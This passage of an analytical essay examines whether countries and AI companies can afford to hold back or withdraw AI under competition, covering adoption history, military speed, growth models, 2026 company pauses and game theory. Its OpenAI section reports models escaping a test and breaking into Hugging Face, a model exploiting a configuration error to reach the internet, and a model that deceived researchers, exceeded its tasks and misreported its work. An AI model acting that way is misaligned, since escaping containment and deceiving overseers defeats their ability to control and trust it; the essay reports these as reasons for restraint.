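Competitive pressure also varies. Dafoe says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics. Geography can shelter a country from the pressure, and competition gives states a reason to adopt a technology only if it provides a real advantage.

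These qualifications make the theory more believable but harder to test. If a society keeps its old ways for two centuries, a defender of the theory can always say that competition must have been weak. A fair test needs a measure of competition that doesn't depend on what the society did.

### Two centuries of adopting technology

Such a measure is central to Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*. They start from the fact that new technology has opponents at home, such as canal owners who lobby against railways. A government weighs these opponents' support against the risk of being too weak in a dispute with another state. If a few states hold nearly all the world's power, a small country that builds railways is still far weaker than they are, so the railways do little to help it in a dispute. If states are more evenly matched, a modest gain in strength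 can decide who backs down. Milner and Solstad therefore expected countries to adopt technology faster when power was spread more evenly.

They tested this on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They measured how concentrated power was using each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel. The use of a technology per person grew by 4.26 per cent in an average year, and by 5.6 per cent, almost a third faster, when concentration was one standard deviation lower. The relationship became about 20 per cent stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which would do little for a country in a conflict. This supports their explanation, because a general economic boom would presumably have spread televisions too.

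Their evidence is limited. They have more than 80,000 observations, but concentration has a single value for the whole world each year, so it varies across fewer than 200 years. When they used one observation per year and accounted for the spread of democracy, the estimated effect shrank by about a third but remained clear. They also found that changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that this order in time does not establish causation.

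Their example of the mechanism is Sweden. For more than 25 years its parliament debated and rejected state funding for railways, while opponents warned, among other things, that trains might spread cholera. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Sweden was not fighting, but the European order that had protected it was breaking down. Parliament soon agreed to pay for the main lines, and Johan August Gripenstedt, a future finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 per cent of government revenue on them. Its politicians had known for years that railways could move troops, but defence now seemed more urgent. At first they worried less about an attack on Sweden than about the indirect consequences of a war more than a thousand miles away.

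Milner and Solstad studied how countries adopt technologies, not how they give them up. Their results suggest that a government under threat will overrule citizens who want to keep a technology out, and it may well overrule citizens who want to take decisions back from one already in use. But they think their theory may fit less well for the most advanced technologies and those closest to military use, because a few powerful states can agree to restrict them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear technology. The most capable AI also comes mostly from two countries, so two centuries of evidence on technologies such as tractors and telephones may be a poor guide to it.

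### When a human check takes too long

Rivalry puts the most direct pressure on military decisions that depend on speed. Suppose two armies are hunting each other's rocket launchers, and a launcher needs three minutes after firing to drive to safety. If an AI system finds the launcher and orders the strike itself, a shell lands within one minute. If an officer first spends four minutes checking the target, the launcher is gone before the shell lands.

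While officers order the strikes in both armies, most launchers escape return fire. If one army lets its AI system order strikes instead, the other loses a launcher almost every time it fires, and its own replies still miss. Its quickest remedy is to remove its officers too. Both armies then lose launchers faster than when they both used officers, and neither has anyone to catch a mistaken target. If one army later puts its officers back, it keeps losing launchers at the higher rate while most of its opponent's escape.

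The pump maker lost money on every pump, but in this example the length of the delay matters. If an officer checks a target in ninety seconds, a shell can land after two and a half minutes, in time to hit the launcher. So an army under pressure can shorten the check instead of dropping it, though a person who has ninety seconds to approve what a machine proposes may not exercise much judgement. For many military decisions, such as where to build a base or whom to promote, seconds don't matter.

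Speed also helps only if the decision is right. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes how armed forces embraced digital systems to save time and labour, much as companies did under market competition. It also points to accidents caused by systems responding to faulty data. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. In 1983, Soviet satellites reported incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

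An army that keeps its officers may therefore lose launchers but avoid killing its own pilots. Whether it loses overall depends on how often the machine is wrong, which the army may not learn until it has fought a war. Before then, a commander can measure the delay an officer adds much more easily than the errors an officer would catch.

### When growth itself speeds up

The two neighbours with growth rates of 2 and 5 per cent drifted apart slowly, and the slower one had decades to change its mind. Tom Davidson considers a much faster divergence in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative and tentative. He supposes that AI and robots can eventually do all work. An economy could then use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output and so more workers. Growth would keep accelerating, and a larger economy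 would grow faster than a smaller one. (He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.)

His formula for the size of an economy after t periods is Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t), where Y0 is its starting size and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the current size. If k is 0.05, an economy of size 2 initially grows at 10 per cent per period, and an economy of size 1 at 5 per cent.

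| Period | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 8 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |

If both economies grew exponentially at the same rate, the larger would stay twice the size of the smaller. In Davidson's formula, it is six times the size by period 8. By period 10 it would be infinitely large, which no real economy can be, so the formula can describe growth at most until energy or materials run short.

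Accelerating growth would also make a temporary withdrawal set an economy back further. Suppose two economies both start at size 2, and one gives up AI for two periods and does not grow during them. If growth were otherwise a steady 5 per cent, that economy would afterwards remain at about 91 per cent of its rival's size. Under Davidson's formula, it would be at size 5 when its rival reached 10, and would still be falling further behind. The numbers are arbitrary and are not an estimate of the effects of withdrawal. The example shows that how far an economy falls behind by waiting depends heavily on whether growth accelerates, which nobody knows.

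One of Davidson's objections to his own argument is that countries trade, so the growth of a trading bloc matters more than that of any member. If an economy of size 2 faces three economies of size 1 that trade freely with one another, the three behave like an economy of size 3. After five periods, the three have reached 12 and the economy that started at 2 has reached only 4. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share if it led in AI, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

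No country is self-sufficient either. Cutting off trade would mean rebuilding industries such as chip-making equipment from scratch. Davidson doesn't find this a strong objection, because a country that expected to double its output every year might accept a short slump. He takes the spread of technology more seriously. The leading country has to discover new technology, while others can copy it, steal it or take apart products they buy. American companies would also compete to sell AI services to factories abroad, and much of the new machinery would end up there. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort, and he doesn't consider the possibility that others would use force to prevent it.

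The spread of technology helps a country that wants AI and is behind, but it does less for one that has chosen not to let AI make its decisions, because that country has no use for systems it won't run. It does make a mistaken withdrawal easier to reverse, since a country that regretted taking authority back could adopt systems that others had already paid to develop.

### Can the leading country afford to slow down?

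An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that the United States could probably slow its AI companies without China doing the same and still keep its lead. Many people assume instead that China would carry on at the same speed and overtake the United States. The analysis covers pacing and delays in releasing new models, but not withdrawing authority from systems already in use.

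The argument starts with Chinese companies' dependence on American ones. Their models trail by about six to seven months. A company that follows closely can train its models on the answers of the leader's models (*distillation*) and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. The top American companies have access to about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated from past trends that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers about half of it. If Chinese companies couldn't follow closely, they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

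A slower leader therefore gives its followers less to copy. If American companies delayed each new model by another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk also considers limits on computing power. Progress requires multiplying computing power, so giving up a large share of it sets a country back less than one might expect.

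If a factor of 16 in computing power is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth a little over three. By this rough estimate, halving the computing power of American companies would cut their lead from about six and a half months to about three, if Chinese companies gained as much from copying as before. A second halving would remove the lead. ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it is therefore plausible for moderate limits and doubtful for severe ones. A fixed cap would also reduce the lead further each year if Chinese computing power kept growing.

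The weakest estimate is how much Chinese companies gain by following, because evidence is scarce and much of it comes from experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek ran on its R1 model. Other estimates vary widely. American companies have begun to block distillation. Anthropic, an American AI company, says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data harvested this way by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects people to find ways around them. If the measures hold, Chinese companies will already have lost much of what they gained from following, so they would lose less from an American slowdown. ChinaTalk adds that they probably copy most in software that writes and runs code, where they are also closest to the frontier.

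Kyle Chan made a similar assessment in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026. He estimated that Chinese models were several months or more behind American ones and said that a shortage of computing power was holding their developers back. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter controls on them, warns that the chance to secure the American lead may not last.

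### From pacing to withdrawal

This argument mostly doesn't apply to a country that takes authority back from AI, because withdrawal slows a rival much less than pacing does, if at all. An American slowdown would hold Chinese companies back because they learn from American models. But a Chinese customs office doesn't learn much from an AI system that clears goods in Los Angeles. If American officials took that work back, an AI system clearing goods in China would carry on as before.

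A lead of several months in building AI models doesn't help a country that doesn't use them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, quotes the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that the balance of economic power between the United States and China will depend mainly on how well each spreads AI through its economy over many decades. Anthropic also counts adoption, along with model quality, as part of the contest. If Ding is right, a country could lose little by giving up a few months at the frontier and still lose a lot by withdrawing AI from its factories and offices.

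If the contest takes decades, as on Ding's timescale, a withdrawal that lasts two or three years, or covers only a few functions, should do little lasting harm. Davidson's formula implies the opposite, so a government's view of the risk depends largely on which kind of growth it expects.

One part of ChinaTalk's reasoning does apply more widely. It expects American companies to lose money if they delay their models, but doesn't assume that the lost revenue would go to Chinese companies. The country that holds back can lose more than its rival gains, as happened with the two ports when some cargo was never shipped. Both amounts matter to a government worried about relative power, and a loss weakens its position less if no rival gains from it.

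Unlike pacing, withdrawal would also let a government put officials back in charge of customs while its laboratories kept improving the software. The government could then return to AI quickly if a rival became threatening. This would make withdrawing less dangerous, although a rival might reasonably doubt that the withdrawal would last.

The rivalry may also be less of a single contest than it seems. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) argues that talk of a race oversimplifies the two countries' goals. American investment is mostly private and strongest in software, while Chinese policy concentrates on self-reliance and lower costs, and China leads in AI for physical machines. If so, the United States might lose little relative to China by withdrawing AI from work that China has little interest in automating.

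### States that gave up weapons

Some states have given up powerful technology on their own, which seems to contradict Dafoe's theory. Dafoe himself discusses Japan, which had firearms when the Tokugawa shoguns came to power around 1600. The shoguns brought gunmakers together in one place and paid them not to make guns, and according to Dafoe the country lost the technology. Noel Perrin had told a similar story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Later historians have qualified it, since lords kept stocks of old matchlocks and farmers used guns to protect their crops from animals. A safer claim is that Japan stopped improving its guns for two centuries.

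The shoguns gave up guns even though guns had been decisive in Japan's civil wars. They could do so because they had defeated their rivals at home and the sea protected them from rivals abroad. Guns also threatened the rule of the samurai, the warrior class, because a peasant could learn to use one quickly. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy cannon, demanded that Japan open itself to trade, and promised to return with more ships. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan had been free to choose only while stronger countries left it alone, as Dafoe's theory implies, although that freedom lasted two hundred years.

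President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, during intense rivalry with the Soviet Union, and ordered American stocks destroyed without waiting for the Soviets to do the same. Jonathan Tucker's "A Farewell to Germs" (2002) traces the decision to a government review, which found that such weapons were slow and unpredictable and that the United States could deter an attack with its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted twenty years later. Although its rival cheated on a large scale, the United States does not seem to have been harmed by unilaterally giving up weapons that added little to the arsenal it already had.

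South Africa gave up a more useful weapon, the nuclear bomb. It had built six by the time F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989, and he had them dismantled before disclosing them publicly in 1993. The apartheid government had wanted them because it feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa. By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and no neighbour had a nuclear weapon. De Klerk said the bombs had become unnecessary and an obstacle to better relations with other countries. Many observers have suspected his government also did not want to leave them to a successor led by the African National Congress.

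Rivalry was weak in Japan and fading in South Africa, and the weapon was of little use to the United States. None of these states gave up something valuable while a dangerous rival kept it. But governments seldom give up weapons they expect to need, so the available examples will naturally be the easy ones. Ukraine comes closer to a hard case. In 1994 it agreed to hand over the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for security assurances, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. But Moscow had controlled the launch codes, and it is unclear whether Ukraine could have turned the warheads into a working deterrent in time.

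All these cases concern weapons, but AI has much wider uses. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz compares it to electricity or the combustion engine, which make many other things possible. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, argue that such general-purpose technologies have had deeper military effects than particular weapons such as aircraft carriers. Nixon could close a weapons programme without slowing American industry, but a country that took AI out of its whole economy might weaken its armed forces even if it kept all its weapons.

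This is a reason to look at each delegated decision separately. If a country puts judges back in charge of bail hearings, its rivals gain almost nothing, just as the Soviet Union gained almost nothing over the United States by keeping its germ weapons. Having officers check targets before a strike is a much harder case, because the other army gains whenever a check takes longer than two minutes.

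## What AI companies did when they held back on their own

Companies that develop AI compete closely. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sell similar services to many of the same businesses, and each releases new models several times a year. In 2026 both held back for a while on their own. Most of that restraint was pacing, but OpenAI also took authority back from AI systems that were already doing its research work, a rare case of unilateral withdrawal by a company with close rivals.

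### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, since September 2023. Under the original rules, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, a commitment quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

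Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept this reasoning in version 3.4, the July 2026 edition.

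The pump maker complained that it would lose money, whereas Anthropic argues that the world would be less safe if it paused and other companies overtook it. That is true only if Anthropic is more careful than those companies. Any developer can believe that about itself, and if two equally careful developers each think the other is careless, neither will pause. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so like the governments in Lindblom's account, it changed course because of a penalty it expected.

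An appendix to version 3.0 lists the cases in which Anthropic would still delay "highly capable" models, which then meant roughly models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

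Suppose instead that a rival is three weeks behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has neither a significant lead nor careful competitors, so it has not promised to delay. It has also made no promise for cases where it can't tell how careful its rivals are. It could still choose to wait, but its written commitments don't cover the situation where waiting would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

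Anthropic kept some of its old policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the company lowered no existing safeguard and added regular public reports on risk. The assessors' first reaction was nevertheless rather negative. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The article adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

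People also disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, acknowledges that readers could easily have believed the company had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One critic in the discussion recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had described the policy as such a commitment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider safety commitments from any AI lab worthless. Rivals could never have relied completely on the old pledge, though, because Anthropic's board could rewrite it.

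*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a different kind of escape clause in OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

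For example, suppose a rival releases a model that helps people break into computer systems, with no safeguards against misuse. OpenAI could argue that relaxing its own restrictions would add little harm because criminals will use the rival's model anyway. If every developer had a clause allowing this, each would only have to stay somewhat more careful than the least careful company. But OpenAI has to announce any adjustment, so outsiders would at least know when competition had weakened its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last.

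### What OpenAI stopped, and when

OpenAI held back several times between July and November 2026, each time after its models had acted without authorisation or produced worrying test results. The most serious incident came in July, when some of its models escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Several of the episodes below involve Astra, OpenAI's most advanced line of models.

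| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | Kind of restraint | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Its staff's use of a long-running AI agent | Withdrawal | Limited use resumed by 20 July, with monitoring |
| After the July attack | Research runs in which its top models could run code or reach the internet | Withdrawal | Runs resumed one by one, with many still paused on 18 August |
| July to August | Some training of its latest models | Pacing | Training resumed after two weeks |
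| Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run | Pacing | The run went ahead |
| 20 September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Both | Work resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| Late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Pacing | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

### Taking authority back inside the company

OpenAI's long-running agent worked on open-ended problems. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, mentions mathematical work that led to a disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The agent's persistence also gave it more opportunities to do things its users did not want. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended access because staff saw failures that its tests had missed. It then built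 new tests from those failures, began monitoring the agent's actions over a whole task, and gave users more control. When OpenAI restored access, the agent had less freedom than before.

The halt after the Hugging Face attack affected much more work. OpenAI stopped running its top models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a narrower and more secure way of running code, then reviewed each remaining piece of work to decide whether it could safely resume. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

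In September 2026 a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and halted their tool use (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Without tools, a model can still answer questions but can't run programs or change files, so the halt removed most of the models' ability to act.

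OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted systems, and it fixed the weaknesses they found. But the company decided for itself when it was safe to restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had separately found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its live safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

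All three withdrawals were easier than the ones governments would face. The agents worked on OpenAI's own research, so no hospital or customs office depended on them. The company still had its researchers, engineers and less capable models. It also had a strong reason to act, because its systems had just caused visible harm. A government whose AI system makes small mistakes every day might never have such a clear reason.

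OpenAI wanted to bring the agents back under tighter control, not return the work to people permanently. That control has a continuing cost. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a task that used to need $100 of computing now needs about $120. A rival that doesn't monitor its agents avoids that expense. The safeguards that remain after a short withdrawal may therefore put a company at a greater competitive disadvantage than the days when the system was off.

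### Slowing the development of new models

For two weeks in August, OpenAI slowed its own development by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. The pause covered only some aspects of training (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

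OpenAI's own rules explain part of this decision. The framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release for any model that reaches "Critical", the higher of its two capability levels. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The written commitment seems to have had some effect, even though OpenAI could have rewritten it. OpenAI did not mention competitors' actions in its announcement.

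Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, was not slowing down in the same way. In mid-August it said that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies might end up on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public. By the end of the month, however, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

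In late September, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected a major improvement, especially in tasks done without human help, but that in tests the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

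GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than OpenAI had planned. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model did better than GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, and that it was the company's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI had delayed one model over safety concerns and then released a more capable one with more monitoring.

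### What restraint cost the companies

Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and about $11.6 billion in the second. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives $16.96 billion for the third quarter, which included Anthropic's own pauses. Quarterly growth slowed from 144 to 47 per cent, but keeping up the earlier rate would have been extraordinary. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic also went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed on the price of short-term computing power and a charge for a donation.

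OpenAI held back more, so its revenue matters more here, but the figures are less reliable. In August, The Business Times reported annualised revenue of more than $40 billion. At the end of September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cited unnamed sources for a figure close to $70 billion. Some of the increase may come from different ways of counting, but neither report suggests that customers were leaving.

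This is weak evidence that restraint costs a company little. Companies earn money from models they have already released, and OpenAI kept selling its own. Gangwar's dates imply that it even launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, during or just before the September halt. Slower research would reduce revenue later if a rival's next model turned out better, but no company held back long enough to test this.

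Investors' valuations are also hard to interpret. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Bloomberg put the figure at $1.25 trillion by November. Investors may have been penalizing OpenAI for the cancelled model. But some investors also cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in one week that autumn, after it disclosed financial details and while investors were growing uneasy about the whole industry. Because both companies' valuations fell, the declines are weak evidence of which company held back more.

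A pause of a year or two would be much harder to afford. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power. About $70 billion of that is due within a year, according to the Business Times, which is slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic has to pay whether or not it trains new models. It had $132 billion in cash and investments, so it could survive a bad year, but it signed its contracts expecting to keep growing. In its prospectus, the company warns investors that its safety commitments could slow it down against rivals.

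Anthropic's founders have limited the power of shareholders, who might otherwise make holding back even harder. One special share gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the stockholder vote, and a trust that owns no equity elects four of the seven directors. Outside investors can sell their shares if they dislike a pause, but they can't easily replace the people who ordered it.

### Calls to slow down together

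On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) lists its three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The remaining two require agreement from others. Amodei wrote that any deal with China must be either verifiable beyond doubt or too limited for cheating to threaten a country's survival.

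Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that the industry should slow down, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Connor Martin, a fellow there, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. He adds that many people in the industry think any technology that can be built eventually will be. They therefore see an indefinite pause as pointless, but think slower progress might leave enough time to develop safeguards.

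Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). He has some support, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all delayed something in 2026 without an agreement. But those delays lasted a few months at most, as far as is known, and each company resumed once it was satisfied with its own repairs. Amodei was asking for a slower pace across the industry, which no company had tried alone.

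OpenAI also asked for binding rules. *Pacing our model development*, an issue of its policy newsletter, called for changes to SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. The same issue announced that OpenAI had joined a project to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in Ohio. Joining the project is consistent with the proposed rules if OpenAI expects to train much larger models under better supervision, but it would be hard to reconcile with a plan for lasting restraint.

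### Who would gain from a slowdown

Smaller developers suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the NPR report *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, published by WKAR, he said that whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market under an industry-wide freeze. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objected that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most computing power, money and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, warned that locked-out rivals would have to sell themselves to the leaders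 or close.

These objections are stronger against a freeze on every company, which would keep Bellamy's institute six months behind, than against a rule that slows only the most advanced developers. Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier" suggests the second kind of rule. If the leaders progressed at half their usual speed for a year while the institute kept its full speed, the institute would make twelve months of progress to their six and catch up. Catching up could take longer, since smaller companies, like the Chinese ones in ChinaTalk's analysis, may depend partly on copying the leaders.

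A coordinated slowdown could also be profitable for the leaders. Training new models is expensive, and each company has to keep doing it because its rivals do. If they all trained less, each could use more of its computing power to serve paying customers and worry less that a better model would soon appear. A developer that feared an accident would therefore ask for much the same agreement as one that wanted less competition.

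The leading companies' conduct gives some evidence about whether they were acting for safety or for profit. OpenAI paused alone in August, a month before Amodei's essay, when it could not count on any rival to follow. AI companies' share prices fell after the essay appeared, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own listing, which is odd if the purpose was to enrich shareholders. Inviting evaluators inside the company restricts the leading companies and places no burden on smaller rivals. But both leading companies kept selling their existing models throughout, and neither offered to let competitors catch up. The critics also have interests of their own. Cohere and Perplexity, which also expressed scepticism to NPR, would gain if the leading companies slowed down and they did not have to.

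In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had made an illegal deal to slow AI development and that subscribers would get slower improvements for their money. American antitrust law lets a company decide on its own to slow down, so OpenAI's pauses were lawful in that respect. An agreement between competitors to offer less can be illegal, but the plaintiffs would have to prove that the companies made one, because executives who publicly praise the same essay have not necessarily made a deal.

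If the plaintiffs did prove an agreement, safety might not be a good defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition was harmful, and Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could try to argue that their case is different, for example by agreeing on specific safety tests and leaving each company free to set its own pace. A law that required every developer to slow down would protect them much better, since they would be complying with the law rather than with a private agreement. But President Donald Trump opposes a slowdown, and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China".

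## Whether withdrawal is a collective-action problem

The AI companies that called for a joint slowdown in 2026 thought they were stuck because none of them wanted to slow down much unless its rivals did too. This is a *collective-action problem*, in which each party acts in its own interest and all end up with an outcome they like less than one they could have reached together. A country that wants to take decisions back from AI may face the same problem. But it needs no agreement if withdrawal would benefit it whatever its rivals do, and an agreement would be pointless if withdrawal wouldn't benefit it even when every rival withdraws.

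### Two countries and one choice

In the earlier example of the two neighbouring ports, each country has an AI system in charge of customs clearance and must decide whether to keep it or withdraw. The result depends on the same five quantities as before: the direct cost (*d*), the competitive penalty (*p*), the rival's gain (*g*), the harm at home (*h*) and the harm spilling over from abroad (*e*). Zero stands for a world in which both countries use AI and it does no harm.

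Let *d* = 2, *p* = 6, *g* = 5, *h* = 4 and *e* = 1. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their relative sizes matter.

| What happens | Result for the country | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their systems | −(*h* + *e*) | −5 |
| Both withdraw | −*d* | −2 |
| It withdraws alone | −(*d* + *p* + *e*) | −9 |
| It keeps its system alone | *g* − *h* | +1 |

If both countries keep their systems, each is harmed by its own system and by its neighbour's. If both withdraw them, the harm stops and the only downside for each is slower clearance. A country that withdraws alone has slower clearance, loses ships to its neighbour and is still exposed to the neighbour's mistakes. A country that keeps its system while its neighbour withdraws gains those ships, but the system still harms its own traders.

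If a minister expects the neighbour to withdraw, withdrawing too would give her country −2 and keeping the system would give it +1, so she keeps it. If she expects the neighbour to keep its system, withdrawing would give −9 and keeping would give −5, so she still keeps it. The neighbour's minister reasons in the same way, and both countries end up at −5, although both would have had −2 if they had both withdrawn. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story about two suspects who each confess even though both would serve less time if neither did.

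A promise alone does not solve the problem. If the ministers promised to withdraw together, each country could still gain 3 by secretly leaving its system on.

### When the answer changes

Now suppose the country that keeps its system gains only 1, because most of the lost ships go to a third country. Being the only one to keep a system then gives −3, which is worse than the −2 from joint withdrawal. The minister would withdraw if she were sure that her neighbour would, but she would still keep the system if she expected the neighbour to keep its own. This is an *assurance game*, in which neither side gains by cheating and each will withdraw if it is confident enough that the other will.

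Suppose the rival's gain is again 5 but the system does much more harm at home, with *h* at 9. If the neighbour keeps its system, withdrawing gives −9 and keeping gives −10. If the neighbour withdraws, withdrawing gives −2 and keeping gives −4. Withdrawing is better in both cases, so there is no collective-action problem.

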